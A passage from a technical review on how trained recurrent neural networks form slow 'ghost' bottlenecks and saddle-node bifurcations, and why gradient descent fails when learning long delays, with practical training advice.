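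A smaller uncertainty is whether the slow points in the rank-two networks are ghosts. Dinc and colleagues located these points by comparing speeds at neighbouring places in the flow. This finds minima of speed but does not check for the sideways attraction that their definition of a ghost requires.

It is unclear how common these mechanisms are, because Dinc and colleagues do not count how many networks used ghosts, curved paths or cycles. They do call the full-rank networks representative and provide training videos for several random seeds. The order of learning was also the same in the rank-two and full-rank networks on each task, which is suggestive, but this compares only two networks per task. Kurtkaya and colleagues surveyed many more networks, but their labels do not test for ghosts, so the counts cannot be taken from that survey either.

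### A decision network reduced to one curve

A 100-unit network provides a clearer case of an input that opens a gate. It performs a task that Mante and colleagues introduced in 2013. The network receives two sensory signals, s₁ and s₂, each positive or negative, and a context cue that indicates which one matters. Its output must match the sign of that signal. During the first part of each trial, only the context cue is on.

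Mante and colleagues explained the computation with a line attractor, a curve of slow points that attracts the state when the sensory signals are off. Marraffa and colleagues instead modelled the movement along the curve. They began at a fixed point and followed its slowest direction outwards as a smooth curve that the state never leaves once it is on it. From simulated trajectories, they fitted the shape of this curve and an equation for motion along it:

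η′ = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

Here η is the position along the curve. With the sensory signals on, this single equation reproduced the full network's trajectories with a mean error of about 0.03 on a normalized measure.

When the sensory signals are off, the state moves toward a stable point near where it starts. On this account, the slow points that looked like a line attractor reflect the state's gradual approach to that one point. Two more stable points, one for each choice, exist throughout the range of inputs in the task, but the state does not reach them while the signals are off.

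Marraffa and colleagues then varied s₂ from −0.15 to 0.15 in the context where it matters. Four saddle-node bifurcations occurred between −0.015 and 0.020, of which two each created a pair of fixed points and two each destroyed a pair. Outside this range, the only fixed points left are the two choices and an unstable point between them. A sufficiently strong signal therefore removes the waiting point, as in the one-variable gate.

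The training inputs were ±0.009, ±0.036 and ±0.15. At ±0.009, which is within the range of the bifurcations, the waiting point may survive, and without noise the state might then never reach a choice. For the stronger inputs, reaction time should depend on the signal through the time spent in the bottleneck. If the waiting point disappears at some s₂ between 0 and 0.020, the square-root law predicts that the bottleneck should last 2.0 to 2.9 times as long at 0.036 as at 0.15, though these inputs may be too far from the bifurcation for the law to be accurate. Response times just above 0.020 would be a better test, but Marraffa and colleagues do not report any.

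The reduced model also shows that the signal selects the choice mainly by changing the flow, like a gate, and only secondarily by pushing the state. At s₂ = 0.036, the part of the input that acts along the curve points towards the wrong answer, but the network still chooses correctly. This is because the signal has moved the unstable point, which separates the states that lead to each choice, to the other side of the starting state.

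Some switches in this network happen without a bifurcation. Marraffa and colleagues held s₁ at −0.15 and s₂ at 0.15 and gradually changed the context cue from one setting to the other. The number and stability of the fixed points stayed the same, but the unstable point moved along the curve and passed the starting state halfway through, which reversed the choice. So when an input changes a decision, an analyst should check whether fixed points have disappeared before calling the mechanism a saddle-node gate.

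### What the curve adds to a list of slow points

Fixed points appear and disappear as s₂ changes, but the curve along which the network's state moves persists. Marraffa and colleagues support this with Fenichel's theorem, which applies because attraction towards the curve is stronger than contraction along it. They checked this condition at the fixed points across the range of inputs. At the bifurcation, where the usual argument fails, they used the smooth curve that exists along the direction of the zero eigenvalue.

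A list of slow points gives their positions and speeds at one input. The reduced equation also gives the direction of motion between them, the boundary between the choices, and how both change with the input. Two networks could have nearly identical lists even if the state stays at a waiting point in one and moves slowly towards a choice in the other.

A line attractor and a single stable waiting point would also behave differently if the sensory signal ended before the state reached a choice. On a line attractor, the state would stay where it was and preserve the evidence so far. With a single waiting point, it would drift back unless it had already crossed a boundary. This difference only shows if the drift is fast enough to matter within a trial, so the analyst needs the rate of return as well as the fixed points.

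Marraffa and colleagues object to subjective thresholds and to linearizing at slow points. They also point out that even a good linear approximation around a fixed point cannot extend over a region that contains a second isolated fixed point or a limit cycle. This seriously limits the use of linearization for analyzing decisions, which depend on the boundary between two or more attractors.

To start the fit, the alternative needs at least one fixed point whose location the analyst roughly knows. In the decision network, the unstable point used as the starting point disappears as s₂ changes, so each input needs its own fitted equation. A search for fixed and slow points is still a sensible first step, because it supplies the starting point.

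### Ghost channels and ghost cycles

A task with several stages may need several bottlenecks in a fixed order. Koch and colleagues call a series of ghosts a ghost channel if every state that leaves one ghost enters the region that leads to the next. If the last ghost leads back to the first, the series is a ghost cycle. In a channel, the total delay is the time spent passing through the ghosts plus the time spent travelling between them, so each ghost's r sets the length of one stage.

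Researchers have more often explained such sequences with chains of saddles, in which the state approaches one saddle, leaves along its unstable direction and arrives near the next. Noise can push the state off a saddle on the wrong side, so that it leaves the sequence. Noise also shortens the stay at each saddle. In a repeating chain, the period is roughly proportional to |ln σ|, where σ is the noise strength, so raising σ from 0.0001 to 0.01 cuts the period by about half.

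Koch and colleagues compared saddles with ghosts by building a channel of each in two dimensions, using four saddles for the saddle channel. They ran each channel from six starting states, 30 times per state. Trajectories stayed closer together in the ghost channel at every noise level, while many left the saddle channel at random. They also compared cycles of saddles and ghosts, after matching the time spent near each saddle or ghost at the lowest noise level. The mean period of the ghost cycle hardly changed over a wide range of noise. Even at noise above 0.01, the system spent about twice as long at the ghosts as travelling between them.

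Ghosts do better in this comparison partly because Koch and colleagues designed each one to attract trajectories from three directions. A ghost with an unstable direction would lose trajectories much as a saddle does. A steady mean period also does not imply that individual periods are regular.

A chain of ghosts, however, can keep time more precisely than a single ghost. By the earlier noise formula, the standard deviation of the time for one full passage grows as T^(5/2). If a network divides the same total delay equally among n ghosts with independent noise, the standard deviation falls by a factor of n². With a noise strength of 0.0001, the standard deviation is about 20 time units for one ghost with a delay of 400, and about 1.2 for four ghosts with delays of 100 each.

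Ghost channels occur in models of charge-density waves, climate tipping and cell signalling, and Koch and colleagues found a ghost cycle in a model of gene regulation. Nobody appears to have reported either structure in a trained recurrent network. The match-to-sample network of Dinc and colleagues is the nearest candidate, because some of its ghosts lie on a cycle. But they do not call it a ghost cycle or show that a state leaving one ghost reliably reaches the next. The 2020 study of transient oscillations described earlier offers another candidate, a series of slow points, but did not establish that these were ghosts.

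Koch and Nandan's software can check this by running GhostID on many trajectories and recording which ghost follows which. In a trained network, the input has to stay fixed during each run, since a change of input could itself carry the state from one ghost to another. The time constants also have to keep their trained values, because changing them can alter the channels between ghosts. In a model of two interacting climate systems, one channel disappeared when Koch and Nandan raised one system's time constant to 3,500. From 18,500 upwards, a new channel led from the same ghost to a different one.

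## Training networks to form bottlenecks, and why it fails

In the equation x′ = r + x², a state that starts in the middle of a ghost waits 100 time units if r is about 0.00025. If training overshoots and pushes r below about 0.00006, the response comes after the trial has ended, and small changes in r no longer affect the training error. Dinc and colleagues solved this problem exactly for the case where r is the only trainable parameter. Their calculation may also explain sudden learning, in which the error stays high for a long time and then drops quickly. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues observed this pattern in networks trained on various short-term memory tasks.

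### The loss in the one-parameter model

The model learns the delayed-activation task described earlier, with a delay of T in a trial of length 2T. To keep the algebra exact, Dinc and colleagues let the output switch from 0 to 1 when x reaches infinity, at t = π/(2√r). The loss is the squared error integrated over the trial. Since the output and the target are always 0 or 1, the loss equals how long the output is wrong.

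| Value of r | Response | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above r* | Before T | T − π/(2√r) | π/(4r^(3/2)) |
| Between r*/4 and r* | Between T and 2T | π/(2√r) − T | −π/(4r^(3/2)) |
| Between 0 and r*/4 | After 2T | T | 0 |
| 0 or below | Never | T | 0 |

The loss is zero at r* = π²/(4T²), where the response comes exactly on time. Reducing r to a quarter of r* doubles the delay to 2T, the end of the trial. Below that value the output is 0 throughout the trial, so the loss is flat and gradient descent can't update r. Dinc and colleagues call this region the no-learning zone.

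The gradient also jumps at the minimum, from −2T³/π² just below r* to +2T³/π² just above it. For T = 100, these values are about −200,000 and +200,000. Near a smooth minimum, the updates would shrink as the gradient approached zero. Here they stay large, so r hops back and forth across the minimum without settling.

### The highest learning rate that works

Gradient descent lowers r by the learning rate α times the gradient. From just above r*, an update lands on the edge of the no-learning zone if it covers the distance ¾r*:

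α* × 2T³/π² = 3π²/(16T²)

α* = (3π⁴/32) T⁻⁵

The constant is about 9.13, so α* is about 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100. When Dinc and colleagues ran gradient descent on the model at a range of learning rates, learning stopped at this value.

Updates that start further above r* have smaller gradients and leave r at a higher value, while updates that start between r*/4 and r* increase r. Therefore, no update can carry r into the no-learning zone from outside when α is below α*, but an update that starts close enough to r* will do so when α is above α*.

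A learning rate just below α* gives the fastest early progress but an inaccurate final delay. At α = 10⁻¹⁰, about a ninth of the critical rate, each step across the minimum still changes the delay by about 4 time units. Keeping the delay within 1% of its target requires a learning rate of about α*/40.

Training code often averages the error over time instead of adding it up. Dividing the loss by T also divides the gradient by T, so the critical rate becomes

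α* = (3π⁴/32) T⁻⁴

which is the form that Kurtkaya and colleagues use. (Averaging over the whole trial, 2T, would double the constant.) Averaging does not make the task any easier, because r still has to move by the same amounts. If the delay doubles, the learning rate has to fall 32-fold with the summed loss and 16-fold with the averaged one.

### Why the loss drops without a bifurcation

Dinc and colleagues started training at r = 10r*, where the gradient is 32 times smaller than at r*. Treating the updates as a continuous flow, the number needed to get from r₀ down to r is

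n = 8(r₀^(5/2) − r^(5/2)) / (5πα)

With T = 100 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, reaching r* takes about 1,530 updates, which agrees with their simulation, where the loss fell abruptly at around 1,500. The first 1,380 updates lower the loss only from 68 to 50, the next 130 lower it to 29, and the last 23 or so bring it to zero. r stays positive throughout this run, so no fixed point appears or disappears. The drop is sudden because the gradient steepens as the delay gets longer.

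A large enough update can cause a bifurcation, though. If α exceeds (4/3)α*, a single step from just above r* can take r below zero. The equation then has a stable fixed point at −√|r|, the state approaches it, and the output stays at 0 however long the trial lasts. Small changes in r move the fixed point but leave the output at 0, so the gradient is also zero.

Between α* and (4/3)α*, training fails even though there is no fixed point. The state would eventually get past the ghost, but only after the trial ends.

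### What happens in rank-one networks

To test these predictions, Dinc and colleagues trained rank-one networks of 100 units on the same task. The delay was 100 milliseconds, or ten time constants, simulated in 20 steps. The output was the sigmoid σ(c(κ − 1)) of the latent variable κ. Its "confidence" c, which determines how sharply the output switches from 0 to 1, was 10.

At a fairly low learning rate, the loss dropped abruptly and the gradient rose sharply as a ghost formed. The number of fixed points never changed. The loss then oscillated, as in the one-parameter model, but the oscillations eventually stopped and the network improved further.

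It did so by increasing the curvature β around the ghost, which the one-parameter model cannot change. The delay depends on the product γβ, so a network can raise β and lower γ without changing the delay. Near the threshold, where the speed is roughly β, the output takes about 0.22/β time constants to rise from 0.25 to 0.75, so a larger β makes the switch sharper.

The network that crossed a saddle-node bifurcation at a higher learning rate got stuck with a gradient near zero. Another network got stuck even though it could adjust c during training.

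The critical learning rate does not carry over as a number, because training changes the weights and biases θ and only indirectly changes r. If the loss depends on θ only through r, one small update changes r by

Δr = −α |∇r|² dL/dr

where ∇r is the gradient of r with respect to all the parameters. The effective learning rate for r is thus α|∇r|². (Dinc and colleagues' printed equations omit |∇r|², which is correct only if it equals 1.) The T⁻⁵ law carries over to the weights only if |∇r|² stays the same as the delay changes, and nothing guarantees that. Dinc and colleagues themselves do not expect trained networks to follow the law exactly, because the networks have many more ways to adjust the flow.

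The exact value of α* is confirmed only in the one-parameter model. The rank-one networks showed the sudden drop, the oscillations, a critical learning rate and the no-learning zone, but only qualitatively. In full-rank networks trained on delayed cue discrimination, Kurtkaya and colleagues found that the highest workable learning rate falls as a power of the delay, but the exponents are uncertain, as discussed earlier.

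### More trainable rank

A rank-one network can solve the delayed-activation task, but networks with more trainable directions learn it more reliably. Full-rank networks tolerated learning rates almost 100 times higher than rank-one networks did. This comparison is not entirely fair, because only the full-rank networks had a trainable output threshold and confidence.

A second experiment gave every network the same trainable output and varied the rank from 1 to 100. Higher-rank networks needed fewer epochs, and the loss dropped up to 100 times sooner at full rank than at rank one. At a very high learning rate, few networks learned the task, and those that did had a rank of at least 10. Some of the speedup may come from the starting weights, since changing the rank also changes them, as Dinc and colleagues acknowledge.

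The formula for Δr does not explain this benefit. At a given solution, extra parameters can only add to |∇r|², which makes the steps in r larger and should make training less stable. The extra parameters probably help in another way, for example by letting the network reshape the flow around the ghost or delay its response through a different mechanism.

Even at full rank, some networks entered the no-learning zone and stayed there. Dinc and colleagues found the same failure in full-rank networks trained on delayed cue discrimination and delayed match-to-sample tasks, with an 80-millisecond delay. The oscillations near the minimum were much weaker, and sometimes absent, in the match-to-sample networks.

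They also checked whether this was the vanishing-gradient problem, in which units saturate and stop responding to changes in their input. In one stuck network, most units were not saturated. Its output was constant and wrong, and small changes to the weights did not alter it.

### Less confident outputs

If the output switches less sharply, it responds to small changes in the state even when the state is far from the threshold. Suppose κ is stuck at 0 and the threshold is 1. With c = 10, the output is 0.00005 and its slope with respect to κ is about 0.00045. With c = 1, the slope is about 0.2, more than 400 times larger, which gives training a usable gradient. But the output is then 0.27 when it should be 0, so the network cannot do the task accurately until c increases again.

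Dinc and colleagues tried this on 100 rank-one networks, which they trained for 6,000 epochs with c = 10 and a learning rate of 0.02. At some point 74 networks learned the task, but 48 were in the no-learning zone at the end. Only 26 never learned the task, so at least 22 of the 48 had learned it and then lost it. When Dinc and colleagues lowered c in the 48 stuck networks and continued training, the gradients returned and the networks relearned the task.

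The results in full-rank networks were more mixed. One hundred networks were trained on delayed cue discrimination with noise, using the Adam optimizer at a learning rate high enough to cause failures. Lowering the confidence after 10,000 epochs and holding it fixed raised accuracy above that of networks whose confidence stayed trainable, and some networks reached perfect performance. With very low confidence, however, learning did not last.

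### Does sudden learning need a bifurcation?

Earlier work identified bifurcations as a main cause of training failures. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, credit Kenji Doya with pointing out in 1992 that a saddle-node bifurcation can make the loss jump even in a network with one unit. They also mention a study by Ribeiro and colleagues that looked for such a link and found none.

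Their own proofs concern networks of piecewise-linear units. In one type of bifurcation, a stable fixed point moves off to infinity as an eigenvalue of the update rule approaches 1, and the loss gradient grows without limit. In a border-collision bifurcation, a fixed point reaches the boundary between two linear regions and either changes its behaviour or vanishes together with another fixed point. The gradient then falls to zero. When two fixed points vanish together, the bifurcation is the nearest piecewise-linear equivalent of a saddle-node bifurcation.

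Eisenmann and colleagues also trained a network with 272 parameters on a voltage recording from a rodent cortical neuron. The network was already reproducing the neuron's spikes well when a bifurcation of the first type sent its activity towards minus infinity and the loss rose sharply. The ghost model mainly explains sudden success rather than sudden failures like this one. Proving that certain bifurcations produce extreme gradients does not show that every sudden change in the loss comes from a bifurcation.

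Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, studied how a small change to the parameters alters a network's trajectories. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, almost all of the effect goes through one number, the bifurcation parameter μ, which plays the role of r:

change in state at time t ≈ s(t) × v × Δμ

Here v is the slow direction and s(t) is the sensitivity of the slow variable to μ. In a 32-unit network with 1,056 parameters, this approximation had an error of about 3% very close to the bifurcation. Dinc and colleagues rely on the same idea when they reduce all the weights to r.

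One analysis predicts a very large sensitivity near the bifurcation and the other predicts a zero gradient. Both can be true because the loss gradient is the product of two factors, the sensitivity of the state to the parameter and the sensitivity of the loss to the state. In the one-parameter model at r = 0, a state that starts at x = 0 has dx/dr = t, which reaches 200 by the end of a trial with T = 100. The first factor is therefore large, but the state is so far below the threshold that the output stays at 0 and the second factor is zero. Lowering the output's confidence makes the second factor nonzero again.

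Hazelden and Shea-Brown did find sudden improvements that coincided with bifurcations. They trained one network to settle at either of two fixed points from some starting states and to follow a closed orbit from others. At about step 8,800, new fixed points formed and the loss on the fixed-point part of the task dropped, but the loss on the orbit part rose. This happened because the large gradient pushed every trajectory in a direction that suited only the fixed points.

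The rank-one network shows that the loss can drop suddenly without a bifurcation when a network learns a delay, since its number of fixed points stayed the same. Producing a delay only requires getting close to a bifurcation, at a distance r* that shrinks as 1/T². A bifurcation is necessary when the task requires more stable states than the network starts with, as the fixed-point part of Hazelden and Shea-Brown's task did. They warn against assuming that every jump in the loss is a bifurcation, because changes in a slow manifold can also cause large sensitivities.

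Both groups propose ways to stabilize training. Eisenmann and colleagues favour generalized teacher forcing, which mixes the network's state during training with states inferred from data. They proved that a suitable mixing strength prevents the bifurcation in which a fixed point escapes to infinity. In one example the loss fell smoothly with this method, but with gradient clipping (a cap on the size of the gradient) it still jumped several times. The method needs target states, however, which a delay task doesn't provide because it specifies only the output.

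Hazelden and Shea-Brown instead rescaled the update along the few directions with the largest sensitivity. Rescaling along three directions removed the large swings in the loss on their two-part task, but rescaling along only one did not.

### Practical advice for training delays

The difficulty of learning a delay depends on its length in time constants, so a delay of 100 milliseconds is much harder for units with a time constant of 5 milliseconds than for units with one of 20. Lengthening the delay in stages also takes far fewer updates. Starting from r = 0.0025 at the critical rate, the one-parameter model needs about 170 updates to learn a delay of 100 and about 5,400 to learn a delay of 200. Once it has learned a delay of 100, it needs fewer than 20 more updates to reach 200, provided that the learning rate is first reduced 32-fold. The delay curriculum of Haviv and colleagues, described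 earlier, lengthened trials in a similar way.

Shortening a learned delay is riskier. The r for a delay of 200 is exactly a quarter of the r for a delay of 100, so halving both the delay and the trial length puts the model on the edge of the no-learning zone.

A longer response period also helps, because a late response then still falls within the trial. Kurtkaya and colleagues' version of the model averages the error over the delay and the response separately. In that version, extending the response period from 5 to 20 time units after a delay of 100 raises the critical rate about threefold.

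**Step size.** A sensible approach is to find the highest learning rate that works at a short delay, using several random seeds, and then reduce it by a factor of 16 to 32 each time the delay doubles. This range comes from the one-parameter model, so the rate still needs checking at each new delay. The rate should fall further once the loss has dropped. Dinc and colleagues warn that momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, can push r past the minimum and into the no-learning zone. They also expect adaptive optimizers to take steps that are too large near the ghost, because they increase the step size while the gradient is small.

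An analyst cannot tell from the loss alone whether a network is still learning or stuck. They also need to check the size of the gradient, and sometimes need to run the network well past the end of the trial to see when it responds.

| Loss | Gradient | When the network responds | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, falling slowly | Small | Too early | The bottleneck is still forming | Keep training |
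| Low but oscillating | Large | Alternately early and late | Steps are too large near the minimum | Lower the learning rate |
| High and flat | Near zero | After the trial | The ghost is too slow | Score a longer trial, or lower the confidence |
| High and flat | Near zero | Never | A stable fixed point holds the state | Lower the confidence, or go back to an earlier checkpoint |

In the one-parameter model, scoring a longer trial can restore the gradient, but nobody appears to have tested this in a trained network. At r = r*/9, for example, the response comes at 3T, so a trial of length 2T gives no gradient but one of length 4T does. This gradient is 27 times steeper than at r*, so the learning rate should be much lower before training resumes.

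Checkpoints are worth saving even after a network has learned the task, because at least 22 of Dinc and colleagues' 100 networks later lost the ability to do it. Tracking the fixed points and the lowest speed across checkpoints also shows whether a sudden change in the loss came from a bifurcation or from a ghost that became slower.
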